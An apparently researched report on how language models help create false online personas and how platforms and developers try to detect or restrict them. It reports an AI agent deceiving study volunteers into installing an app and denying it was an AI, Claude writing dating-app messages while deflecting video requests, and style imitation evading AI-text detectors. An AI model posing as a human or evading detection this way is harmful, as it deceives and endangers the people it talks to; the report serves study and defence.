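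Gupta and Ishihara gave newer models a harder task, asking them to review kinds of product that the samples did not cover. They measured how far apart two texts were in style and found the cut-off that best separated pairs by the same person from pairs by different people. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the samples was below that cut-off. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. The other three models never succeeded.

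The copying behind Gemini's lead was extensive. With a simple prompt, the model reproduced 743 sentences from the samples word for word. A longer prompt that told it not to copy reduced the total only to 690. Using the same comparison, Gupta and Ishihara found 58 repeated sentences among the reviewers' own reviews.

Gupta and Ishihara chose reviewers whose style was unusually consistent, which made the task easier in one respect than it would be in real life. Even within that group, five of the six models did better with the more consistent writers. Whether a writer's style was unusual made no reliable difference to how well the models did.

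Authorship software may be harder to fool than a victim's friends or relatives. Gupta and Ishihara cite studies in which human readers failed to notice that a model was imitating an individual. They kept their own prompts simple because they expect most offenders to avoid technical effort, but they cite a study in which more elaborate attacks got past authorship software up to 78% of the time. They recommend repeating such tests regularly as models improve.

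Their measurements also help explain why posing as a type of person is easier than posing as a particular person. On their scale, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. Claude's imitations were 0.38 from the person they were meant to match, about as far as a stranger's review would be. Someone impersonating that person would therefore have failed, but the gap doesn't matter to someone inventing a reviewer, because an invented woman of 60 should write differently from every real one.

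GPT-5.2's imitations were 0.45 from their targets, a greater distance than between the writing of two strangers. Gupta and Ishihara found that most of the models had a recognisable style. This could be a problem for an invented persona as well as for an impersonator, since a reader who recognises the model has no reason to believe the person is real.

A much wider range of writing can also pass for a group's than for one person's. Many of the men and women on Twitter used vocabulary more typical of the other gender, so a message that sounds only faintly female could still have come from a real woman. The hardest reader to fool is probably a member of the group. A 14-year-old chatting with someone who claims to be 14 can compare that person with hundreds of real classmates, and none of these experiments tested whether a model could convince her.

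## Does wording decide whether people trust a false persona?

A person can believe that a stranger online is a 33-year-old woman without trusting her enough to send money. Rewriting a fraudster's messages may help create that belief. Trust can also come from how quickly the stranger replies, how much interest she shows and how well her story holds together, so an experiment has to separate the effect of wording from the effects of these other factors.

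### Language models in the scam compounds

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In this fraud, a scammer builds a close relationship with the victim by text, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The insiders included 115 low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

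Workers first message many strangers and drop those who have little money or seldom reply. They spend weeks or months winning the trust of the rest, then hand them to senior staff, who take their money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, following scripts and detailed playbooks. Models might take over this scripted chat, but the figure does not measure how much of it they already do.

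Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders about AI from 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate, to draft replies from the chat history, and to restyle rough drafts, which is style transfer in the ordinary sense. Gressel and colleagues' example of a target style, "upper-class professional", concerns class and occupation rather than gender or age.

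The personas did have a gender and an age. One survivor had played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The syndicate protected this persona by choosing an industry that most men would not ask much about, rather than by perfecting her writing style.

The insiders also said that cost was the main obstacle to automating whole conversations, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model through its API. So the argument that models make false personas cheap did not yet hold in 2025, at least for these compounds. The studio behind the dating apps of 2026, which had Claude write millions of messages, evidently concluded otherwise.

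### A week of chat with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust as well as a person can. They asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online and did not know that one of the strangers was an AI agent, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Twenty-two people completed the week.

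The AI agent and the human partner both claimed to be of the opposite gender to the volunteer but kept the conversation platonic. The agent posed as a 31-year-old male software engineer or a 33-year-old female social media consultant, and the human partners worked from similar personas and the same instructions. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human partners' requests.

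They also gave the AI higher scores on trust questionnaires. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The gap for reliability was small enough that chance could explain it.

About ten of the 22 volunteers installed the AI's app, and about four installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but that depends on how many people installed both, because a suitable test counts only people who installed just one. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six people installed only the AI's and nobody installed only the human's. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

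The two requests also differed, since the human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI recommended a productivity app, each with its own pretext. Some volunteers may have found a productivity app more useful.

The AI's attentiveness is the most likely explanation for the higher trust. Volunteers sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI. One called it "a very good listener", and another described its company as "almost addictive". The human partners were university recruits who had six hours of training and took part as part of their normal work. They lacked a scam worker's months of practice and fear of punishment, so the experiment compares an AI that doesn't tire with fairly casual human deceivers.

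The experiment did not test the effect of demographic style. Each volunteer's two partners claimed the same gender and similar ages, and nobody varied how male, female, young or old the messages sounded. Some human partners may have been less convincing in character than the model, but the experiment did not measure that.

The study does hint that people may overlook slips by a partner they like. The agent sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, and the volunteers readily accepted its apology for being forgetful. One volunteer briefly suspected that her partner was an AI because his answers were so kind, and asked whether he was using one to reply. He said he was typing between work projects, and she believed him. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed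 this to hindsight. The clues had been there all week, but people who liked their partner had explained them away. People might also forgive an odd turn of phrase from a supposed woman of 33, which would leave a rewriting tool with less to fix.

### How to isolate the effect of style

An experiment on demographic style would have to keep everything else the same. One model could write every reply, so that content, timing and attentiveness did not differ between groups. Each reply would then be rewritten, before the participant saw it, to sound like the persona's stated gender and age, a different gender and age, or no particular gender or age. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of these versions. Every participant would see the same name and photograph and receive the same harmless request at the end.

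Comparing the matching and mismatched styles with the neutral one would show what a deceiver gains from demographic rewriting and what he loses by getting the style wrong. The loss could matter more than the gain. The researchers could also withhold the persona's name, photograph, age and gender from half the participants, to see whether style affects trust more when readers have little else to judge by.

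Such an experiment would need far more than 22 people. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of participants who comply in two groups, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$
n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If a matching style raised compliance from 40% to 50%, the researchers would need about 385 people in each group. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many.

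### Stating an age and sounding that age

Drouin, Egan and colleagues (2018), in *I'm 13. I'm online. U believe me?*, used a partly similar design with human writers. Sixteen students aged 19 to 38, told to "chat like a teenager", posed as a 13-year-old girl or boy in private online chats with 262 adults. In some chats they stated the persona's age and gender, with or without a picture. In others they mentioned only the persona's school grade, or gave none of this information.

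When the students stated both an age and a gender, 83% to 88% of the adults believed the age and 94% to 98% believed the gender. The adults' average age estimate was 13 to 14 in every condition except the one where the students gave no information, so a teenage style alone did not lead readers to the intended age.

Wording still had some influence. Students who used more words typical of analytical writing seemed older to the adults, and almost all the adults said they had relied on several cues, including both content and style. But even if wording had caused every doubt about the stated age, perfect wording would have convinced only another 12% to 17% of the adults. Real 13-year-olds might not have done much better, but Drouin and colleagues had none for comparison.

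### Men and women who swapped places in a game

Players of the Turing Game, an online chat game that researchers at Georgia Tech released in 1999, had much more reason to be suspicious. In its most popular version, the contestants all claimed to be women or all claimed to be men, and some were lying. The other players asked questions and rated each contestant from 0 (certainly lying) to 10 (certainly genuine). *Assessing Gender Authenticity in Computer-Mediated Language Use* (Herring and Martinson, 2004) analysed 39 games with 73 contestants.

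| Average rating for authenticity | Claimed to be a woman | Claimed to be a man |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.16 | 4.47 |
| Men | 5.00 | 4.49 |

Men posing as women received the highest average rating, and women who told the truth received the lowest. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but nothing in them suggests that the judges could tell who was lying. The judges were wrong in 53% of the 47 performances that Herring and Martinson could score as right or wrong.

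The judges relied mainly on stereotyped content, which is easy to fake. In games where everyone claimed to be a man, 72% of the winners' answers were stereotypically male, on subjects such as cars or pornography, compared with 50% of the losers'. Stereotyped answers gave no such advantage when everyone claimed to be a woman. Experienced players told the game's designers that they distrusted overly stereotypical answers, and some questions about shopping or crying may have been traps.

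Message length was a clue to gender, but the judges seem to have misinterpreted it. Among contestants who claimed to be men, the real men averaged 15.8 words per message and the women 11.8. But players believed that men write less, and the winners of these games wrote shorter messages than the losers.

Herring and Martinson conclude that the contestants' style revealed their real gender and that the judges overlooked it. Apart from message length, their counts offer little support for this. They counted features that earlier research had linked to men, such as swearing and challenges, and features linked to women, such as hedges and apologies. The features linked to men made up 38% of the total for men and 37% for women.

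Their explanation for the judges' errors is still useful. A contestant can easily decide to mention football but finds it hard to control how often he hedges or apologises, so style should be the more reliable signal. A language model removes much of that difficulty because it can adjust style as easily as content. But this helps a deceiver little if readers ignore style, as these judges seem to have done.

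Readers appear to judge gender by style when they have no other evidence. Herring and Martinson cite an experiment by Thomson and Murachver in which students recognised women's emails even after the researchers had removed signs of the topic, though the researchers had picked emails that illustrated gendered styles. In another experiment, by Hills, people emailed a stranger while posing as the other gender, without being allowed to mention gender. On a scale from 1 for "definitely female" to 7 for "definitely male", the men posing as women averaged 3.80 and the women posing as men 4.33. Both averages were only slightly on the intended side of the midpoint. A rewriting tool would help most in a case like this, where the writer cannot simply state a gender.

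### Police officers who take over a child's account

Once a child who has been groomed online is safe, British police sometimes take over the child's account to identify and arrest the offender. This is harder than inventing a persona, because the officer has to imitate a particular child whose earlier messages the offender has read. The linguists Tim Grant and Nicci MacLeod, who helped to train such officers, studied what gives an impersonator away.

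Grant and MacLeod's *Assuming Identities Online* (2016) describes an experiment in which 36 students and trainee officers worked in groups of three. One person chatted with a second for 15 minutes, knowing that the third would secretly take over from the second at some point, and then had to say when the switch had happened. Differences in features such as spelling and punctuation aroused suspicion first. But 69% of the undergraduates' judgements mentioned timing or message length, which a tool that only rewords messages might not correct.

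MacLeod and Grant, in *Linguistic Levels of Identity Assumption in Undercover Online Operations* (2017), compared trainees' practice chats before and after a few hours of linguistics instruction. The trainees imitated a real 14-year-old girl from a closed case, while an instructor played the offender. Before the instruction, they tended to write like stereotypical teenagers. Five of the seven used "lol", which the girl never did in her recorded chats, and they dropped the final "g" from words such as "going" almost 90% of the time, compared with 18% for the girl. Some asked one question after another, as police interviewers do, and some avoided subjects the girl had been willing to discuss.

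After the instruction, their spelling came closer to hers, and the instructors challenged them less about language. The remaining challenges were mostly about things like slow typing, factual inconsistencies, and refusing to use a webcam or talk on the phone.

The instructors knew that they were talking to trainees, so their challenges show what experts expect an offender to notice. Real offenders may be more suspicious. MacLeod and Grant quote an exchange from a hidden online forum in which a newcomer claimed to be a 14-year-old girl and another user replied by calling the newcomer "Officer". No wording would have convinced a reader who disbelieved the claim itself.

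A refusal to appear on camera has also become a less reliable warning sign. Insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that scam compounds routinely used face-swapping software for brief video calls.

### Can children recognise an adult?

Children have far less reason than criminals to expect deception. Lancaster University's Isis project tested children's ability to spot it, years before chatbots could help people deceive them. In *Can you spot a stranger on the net?*, May-Chahal, one of the researchers, describes how pupils at two secondary schools in the north of England chatted over a school network with strangers, who were either other pupils or teachers posing as children. The pupils then guessed each stranger's age and gender. Only 16% of 743 guesses were correct, with accuracy rising from 10% among the youngest pupils to 22% among those aged 15 and 16. Of 260 guesses about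 gender, 10% were correct.

The figure for gender is suspiciously low, because random guesses would be right about half the time. The teachers may have posed convincingly as the other gender, or the scoring may have counted "don't know" as wrong. The 16% is also hard to interpret. According to Tes' *Textspeak lulls students into false sense of security*, it refers to guesses about whether the stranger was an adult or a child. But a pupil who assumed every stranger was a child would have been right about all the actual children, so the figure probably covers mainly the teachers.

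A safer reading is The Independent's report that about four in five children mistook an adult stranger they were chatting to for a teenager, and that even 17-year-olds were fooled.

Many pupils thought a stranger was their own age because the stranger talked about familiar worries, such as weight or falling out with friends. Others trusted text abbreviations, slang and spelling mistakes because they thought older people don't type like that. They took talk of body image as a sign of a girl and talk of football as a sign of a boy. In The Engineer's *Language analysis tool to ascertain age and gender*, project leader Awais Rashid said that the strategies children used to work out who they were talking to also led them to wrong decisions.

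Style did expose some of the teachers. A final-year pupil told May-Chahal's team that one stranger's text language seemed "a bit too practised", because real conversations usually mix it with ordinary words. The trainee officers also overused text language.

The teachers had no special tools, yet most pupils believed them. If four in five children already believe an adult who writes unaided, perfect wording could deceive at most one more in five. That increase is proportionally small, though the harm to a child who would otherwise have noticed the deception would not be small.

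### Pupils against their AI doubles

Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, instead told children that impostors were present. At an American summer camp, middle-school pupils played a chat game in groups of three. Each pupil had an AI double that was given the pupil's name and hobby and copied the pupil's writing style. All six players chatted under code names in 100-second rounds, and after each round the pupils voted on whom to remove as an AI.

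On the first day, 79.3% of their votes were correct. Before the second day's games, the pupils filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the doubles became more like them. Accuracy still rose to 86.7%, though by the simplest test a change this large would happen by chance 10% of the time.

These percentages somewhat overstate the pupils' skill at spotting AIs. In the first round, a pupil who voted at random for one of the other five players would have picked an AI 60% of the time, and each pupil could easily recognise their own AI double. The doubles also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They repeated themselves, used slang that one pupil had not heard "in like three years", and wrote messages almost four times as long as the pupils' own.

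The change in tactics is more informative than the scores. At first many pupils judged by wording, and some voted out classmates whose spelling and grammar were too good. By the second day they had begun to ask about details the doubles had no access to, such as the colour of the wall. The share of messages using such knowledge rose from 3% to 15.4%. A better model would write more like a child but would still lack access to those details.

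That defence depended on the children being in the same room. A 14-year-old who meets a stranger in an online game can't use it, and usually has no warning that anyone is pretending. The test also might not expose an adult who writes his own messages and uses a model only for style. Schumacher and colleagues tested whether pupils could spot an AI among children, not whether they could spot an adult.

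### Where text is most of the evidence

Readers have little besides the text to go on when they read an anonymous review or forum comment, talk in a support group whose members hide their names, or, as children, receive a first message in a game. Style can then change the gender or age they perceive, particularly if the writer never mentions either. But deceivers often have no reason to rely on style alone. The accounts on r/changemyview claimed their identities outright, and most of the adults in the experiment by Drouin and colleagues believed a stated age. When a deceiver can state a gender and age, rewriting is mainly useful for keeping the style from contradicting the claim.

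Long private conversations are also mostly text, but they give the reader time to form an attachment. The volunteers who trusted the AI most seem to have valued its patience and interest, and they forgave mistakes much worse than an unlikely choice of words. A model's ability to answer warmly at any hour therefore probably helps a romance fraud more than its ability to sound like a 33-year-old.

Wording matters less when people can check a persona in other ways. A student can ask a supposed classmate about yesterday's lesson, an employee can phone the colleague who seems to have emailed her, and a buyer can refuse to pay until the goods arrive. A persona with convincing wording still fails if the person behind it cannot pass these checks.

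The deceiver can partly control which of these situations the target is in. Scam workers move promising targets from dating sites to encrypted apps, where the site's moderators cannot see the conversation, and the studio behind the dating apps told Claude to deflect requests for photos and video calls. As a result, a target who at first had a profile, a platform and the possibility of meeting to judge by can end up with little more than the messages.

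## Can platforms detect a false persona?

A target who has only the messages will struggle to catch a deceiver, but the company that runs the dating site or forum has more information. It can run software on every message to check whether AI wrote it, compare accounts to see whether the same person runs more than one, and ask users to prove their age or gender. Detecting AI text is not enough to identify a false persona, since an honest woman of 70 might use a chatbot to tidy her English, and Tom MacMaster used no AI when he deceived thousands of readers as Amina.

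### Recognising text that AI has rewritten

Software can now detect most text that a model wrote from scratch. AI-text detectors are either classifiers trained for the task or general models prompted to judge who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on 36,427 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model, and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

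Human drafts rewritten by a model are harder to detect, because a person supplied the content and the model supplied only the wording. Desai and colleagues call this category "human ideas, AI prose" and include in it any human text that a model reworded or polished. The table shows how often detectors correctly identified who wrote the prose in a sample of 860 documents.

| Detector | Human ideas and prose | AI ideas and prose | Human ideas, AI prose |
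|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 96.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.6% | 96.5% | 78.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open weights) | 98.7% | 95.1% | 61.9% |
| ProseLens (trained detector) | 100% | 93.4% | 48.2% |
| Pangram 4.1 (trained detector) | 100% | 96.5% | not scored |

The best general models correctly judged about 80% of rewritten drafts, compared with 48% for ProseLens. Human content in a draft can mislead even a strong model. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it cited a date in the draft as proof that the text was older than language models.

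Pangram has no score in the last column because it counts a text as AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing. Desai and colleagues count any edit, and in their most lightly edited set the model had typically changed 2% of the words. Making a man's message sound like a woman's would often take more changes than that, so such a rewrite may be easier to detect than the 80% suggests. But their documents averaged 751 words, far more than a chat message.

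Researchers disagree on whether flagging a rewritten draft is a success. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) treats it as a possible false accusation, since a person wrote the original. The study tested two commercial detectors on human-written abstracts that a model had refined. Pangram flagged 64–80% of them, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. Academic conferences that let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews, but not to generate them, need a detector that can distinguish polished reviews from generated ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found none that could do so consistently.

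A change of style can also hide text that AI wrote from scratch. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. The detectors missed at most 1% of the passages that models wrote from a basic prompt, but 10–18% of those that imitated a particular author. Most of the misses by Pangram, one of the detectors, were in scientific writing, and it missed only 4% of the imitated blog posts, which are closer to what a persona might write. Epoch did not test imitation of a gender or an age group.

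### Short messages

A detector gathers a little evidence from each word, so its scores vary more on short texts. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a threshold, the score above which a detector flags a text. Suppose that a threshold wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of human texts that are $n_0$ tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If human writing gets the same average score at every length, the share it flags at $n$ tokens is

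$$
\alpha_n = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n_0}}\right)
$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below $x$, and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point that a draw exceeds with probability $\alpha$. A threshold that flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens therefore flags 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

Janga and Zhan found a similar pattern in Binoculars, a freely available detector. A threshold set to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29% at 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of AI texts at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. They propose that detectors give no verdict at lengths where they catch too few AI texts. Janga and Zhan tested only three older methods, so the general models that Desai and colleagues used may do better on short texts.

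Short messages are harder to classify, but a platform can partly avoid this problem by judging an account's messages together, unless the account posts only once. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), detectors were more accurate on social media posts of over 150 characters than on posts of 50, and text from larger models was harder to recognise.

AI-text detectors make more mistakes with some writers than with others. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an early test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The rate fell to 12% after AI had revised the essays. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, compared detectors on essays by 2,569 students, mostly Asian learners of English. The writers' level of English affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors,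 while gender affected only some. Current detectors make far fewer such errors on the standard tests, but *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that professional editing by a human can still change a detector's verdict.

### What a flag is worth

When few messages are AI-written, even a small false-positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Take a platform with a million messages, of which AI rewrote 1%, and a detector that catches 80% of those. It correctly flags 8,000 messages. If it also flags a share $f$ of the other 990,000, the proportion of its flags that are correct is

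$$
\frac{8{,}000}{8{,}000 + 990{,}000 f}
$$

| False-positive rate | Human messages wrongly flagged | All flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99 | 8,099 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 17,900 | 45% |
| 29% | 287,100 | 295,100 | 3% |

The lowest rate in the table is realistic for long texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period (about 0.01%). Newer writing may be harder to judge. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human, though AI may have written some of them. The highest rate comes from using Binoculars on 10-token texts with the threshold meant for long ones. For simplicity, the table assumes that the detector would still catch 80%.

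A platform that tries to catch more rewrites can also wrongly flag more human writing. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a "mixed" verdict, which is a natural label for a human draft reworded by a model. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The detectors very rarely labelled these essays simply "AI", but counting "mixed" and less confident verdicts as well raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

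Cost is less of an obstacle to detection than it used to be. Desai and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol costs \$27 per 1,000 documents, compared with \$376 for Pangram 4.1. At Sol's price, a platform could check a million documents of similar length for \$27,000.

Even a correct flag shows only that someone used AI on the text. Most people who rewrite messages with AI do so to improve their grammar, translate or sound more polite, without posing as anyone, and a few want to hide their gender for safety. If one in 100 rewritten messages came from a false persona (an invented figure), those messages would account for 80 of the detector's 8,099 flags at the lowest false-positive rate. That means 99% of the flags would be on AI text, but only 1% would be on deceptive messages. Deception would have to be very common among people who rewrite with AI before a flag could justify closing an account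 for fraud. Where a forum's rules or the law require a label on AI text, a correct flag may be evidence of a different offence, failing to label it.

### Matching a persona to another account

A platform that has banned a fraudster wants to know whether he has come back under another name, and one that suspects sockpuppets wants to know whether one person runs them all. Desai and colleagues tested how well a model can name a writer from a single text, with no web search and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Its success depended on how much the user had written in the same forum over the previous year:

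| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments attributed to the right account |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1–50 | 13% |
| More than 500 | 69% |

The model seems to rely on what it learned about a writer during training. Desai and colleagues also had it rate its familiarity with each username. It named the right account in all five attempts for only 0.4% of the 281 comments by users it rated as completely unfamiliar.

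A new persona account has no history for a model to have learned, so this method cannot identify its operator from the account alone. It might identify an operator who also posts a lot under a name the model has learned, but AI rewriting makes that less likely. Opus 5.5 identified the writers of 16.8% of Reddit comments, but only 10.4% after Gemini 4 Argon had paraphrased the comments to disguise their style. The models identified the reviewer for only 1–4% of public peer reviews that Pangram labelled AI-generated. This kind of recognition can therefore expose a whistleblower with a busy Reddit account, but not a scam worker who has never published anything.

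A match in writing style also doesn't prove who wrote a text. Given only a username and a forum, Opus 5.5 could imitate some of the Reddit users it was familiar with. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it was very familiar with and had identified from real comments, it mistook at least one of its own two imitations for the real user's writing.

Platforms also hold the full history of every account, so they can compare accounts more thoroughly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise each account's interests, background and habits. A search then found the 15 most similar accounts, a model chose the most likely match, and another model ranked all the proposed matches by plausibility. To test this, the researchers split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and mixed the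 later parts with those of 5,000 other people. The method correctly matched about a third of the users when set so that 99% of its proposed matches were right.

The method did much worse when the two accounts had little in common. Another test compared what people wrote in a general film forum with what the same people wrote in specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. At the same 99% standard, the method matched 2.8% of the users. At a looser 90% standard, it matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

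False personas would probably be harder to match than these users, because an operator can give each persona a new home town and hobbies, while a real person keeps the same ones. Every user in these tests also had a match, whereas most new accounts on a real platform do not belong to a banned fraudster. Lermen and colleagues note that when true matches are very rare, most proposed matches will be wrong. Most flags in the base-rate example were wrong for the same reason.

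### Whether lying leaves a trace in style

A platform might instead look for signs of lying in the text itself. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed studies that reported such signs and found that the signs did not carry over from one kind of text to another. Five of the studies linked deception to frequent use of words like "I", and four linked it to infrequent use. Either is plausible, since a liar may say "I" often to sound like a witness or avoid it because he was never there. Gröndahl and Asokan concluded that there was no evidence that deception leaves a stylistic trace independent of subject matter. They recommended comparing the content of texts, which could expose a batch of fake reviews that all make the same points.

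A later experiment supports them. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) had people argue for statements in German or English and say whether they believed them. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. The usual signs of lying were almost unrelated to deception in these texts. Classifiers and language models did little better than chance, although some did well on older collections. Velutharambath and colleagues think earlier successes came largely from quirks in how researchers had collected the texts.

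*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure, an estimated average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 classifiers, where guessing would score 50%. Large language models had not improved accuracy. But only about 12% of the reports reviewed used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify, and classifiers were less accurate on collections they had not been trained on. The two results are compatible because a classifier can learn how people fake hotel reviews in one collection without learning anything about lying in general.

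A classifier with 74.4% accuracy would be far too inaccurate for a platform to use. If 1% of accounts were false and the classifier were equally accurate on false and genuine ones, about 97 of every 100 accounts it flagged would be genuine.

Lie detection is also poorly suited to false personas because much of what the writer says can be true. Gröndahl and Asokan distinguish a false statement from a false impression of the writer's authority or motives. A man posing as a retired nurse may give sound advice about blood pressure in every message and lie only about having been a nurse. If a model rewrites his messages, it may also remove any signs of lying in his wording.

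### Checks on behaviour, faces and documents

Platforms can also check details that don't depend on what the persona writes, such as where an account logs in from, which device it uses, when it is active and whether it has the same payment details as other accounts. Amina's logins from Edinburgh were evidence of this kind. Such checks can find groups of accounts run by one operator, even if every persona sounds different, but they reveal little about the operator's age or gender. They also produce false alarms, because a woman hiding her location from a stalker can look much like a fraudster. These checks require the platform to keep records of everyone's logins.

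OpenAI says its system for estimating age considers how long a ChatGPT account has existed, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the user has stated. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that by August 2026 the company was moving every user it judged to be under 18 to a restricted teen version. The estimate can change, so an account may move to the teen version after a period in the adult one, according to OpenAI's help page.

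Adults whom ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes for teenagers have to prove their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from such users, whom an outside company, Persona, may ask for an official ID or a selfie video. The complaints show that the system makes mistakes but not how often. Misjudged adults lose more privacy than those the system judges correctly, because only they have to submit an ID or video.

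OpenAI's age classification applies to the person using ChatGPT, and the result isn't passed to the site where a message is posted. If a 40-year-old man asks ChatGPT to make a message sound like a 14-year-old's, OpenAI may correctly classify him as an adult, but the operator of the children's game where he posts it won't be told.

A platform could itself ask for a selfie and use software to estimate the user's age from it. The US standards agency NIST continually tests such software. In 2014 the most accurate program was wrong by 4.3 years on average. In February 2026 one program had an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

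NIST's "Challenge 25" test imitates a shop that asks for ID from anyone who looks under 25. A false positive is a minor whom the software judges to be 25 or older. In 2024, false-positive rates on one set of photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, Biometric Update reported. By May 2026 the best program's rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, though accuracy still varied with sex and region of origin. The seven-year margin above 18 keeps out more minors but also requires many adults in their early twenties to show a document.

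The test measures whether minors can pass as adults, but the danger to children from false personas is adults who pass as children. An average error of two or three years matters less here, because software that cannot tell 14 from 16 should still usually be able to tell a 40-year-old man from a 14-year-old. An adult may try to show the camera someone else's face, and people in scam compounds already swap faces on video calls, so the platform must also check that the face is live and unaltered. Everyone who takes the test, including children, has to let a company see their face.

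A passport or driving licence gives an exact date of birth and usually a sex. How often checking a document fails depends on how well the checker spots forged and borrowed ones. Cambodian scammers, for example, have used AI to make pictures of forged passports. Even a genuine document proves only who opened the account, and someone or something else may write the messages. Claude, for example, wrote messages for dating apps whose gig workers appeared on video calls.

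Document checks pose the greatest risk to privacy, because they can tie a pseudonym to a legal name. NYU Stern's *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* warns that IDs and face scans give a platform a great deal of sensitive information, even if the company promises to delete it immediately. A single leak could expose a dissident who has carefully protected their identity for years.

Credentials that prove only an age range let a website check a user's age without learning their name or birthday. A bank or government office that already knows someone's date of birth signs a digital statement such as "over 18" and stores it on that person's phone. When a website requests proof of age, the phone sends the statement and the site checks the signature. Some designs create a new proof each time, so that two websites cannot match their proofs to the same person. Such a credential is only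 as reliable as the issuer's records, and a teenager can still borrow a parent's phone.

Checking only a user's age band also leaves much room for deception. A 25-year-old fraudster who poses as a 60-year-old widow would still pass a check that he is over 18. A site for children would need proof that a user is under 18, and many children have no official document that an issuer could use to provide it. Their schools might be able to vouch for them, but the site would then depend on thousands of schools to keep those records secure.

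A credential could state gender in the same way, but a forum that required one would expose women who hide their gender to avoid harassment. The credential would also misstate the gender of transgender people whose documents are out of date. A dating app has a better reason to ask for one, since its users choose partners partly by gender. It could make the check optional and let users decide whether to talk to people who have not completed it.

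## What developers of models and rewriting tools can restrict

The company that runs a model sees the request when someone asks it to make a man's message sound like a teenage girl's. A dating app can check its users' ages, but it doesn't see that request. The model's company can forbid such requests in its terms, train the model to refuse them, or watch for accounts that misuse the answers. The maker of a narrower rewriting tool can also leave out the option to change the writer's apparent age or gender.

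### What the policies forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all prohibit fraud and restrict impersonation, but their rules on invented people differ. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most explicit rules. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The policy forbids users to create "fake personas or accounts" to mislead people about where content comes from, how widely a view is held, or whether they are talking to a human. Its examples include sockpuppets and fake reviews. It also lists "generating content designed to impersonate a minor" as a way of helping someone groom a child.

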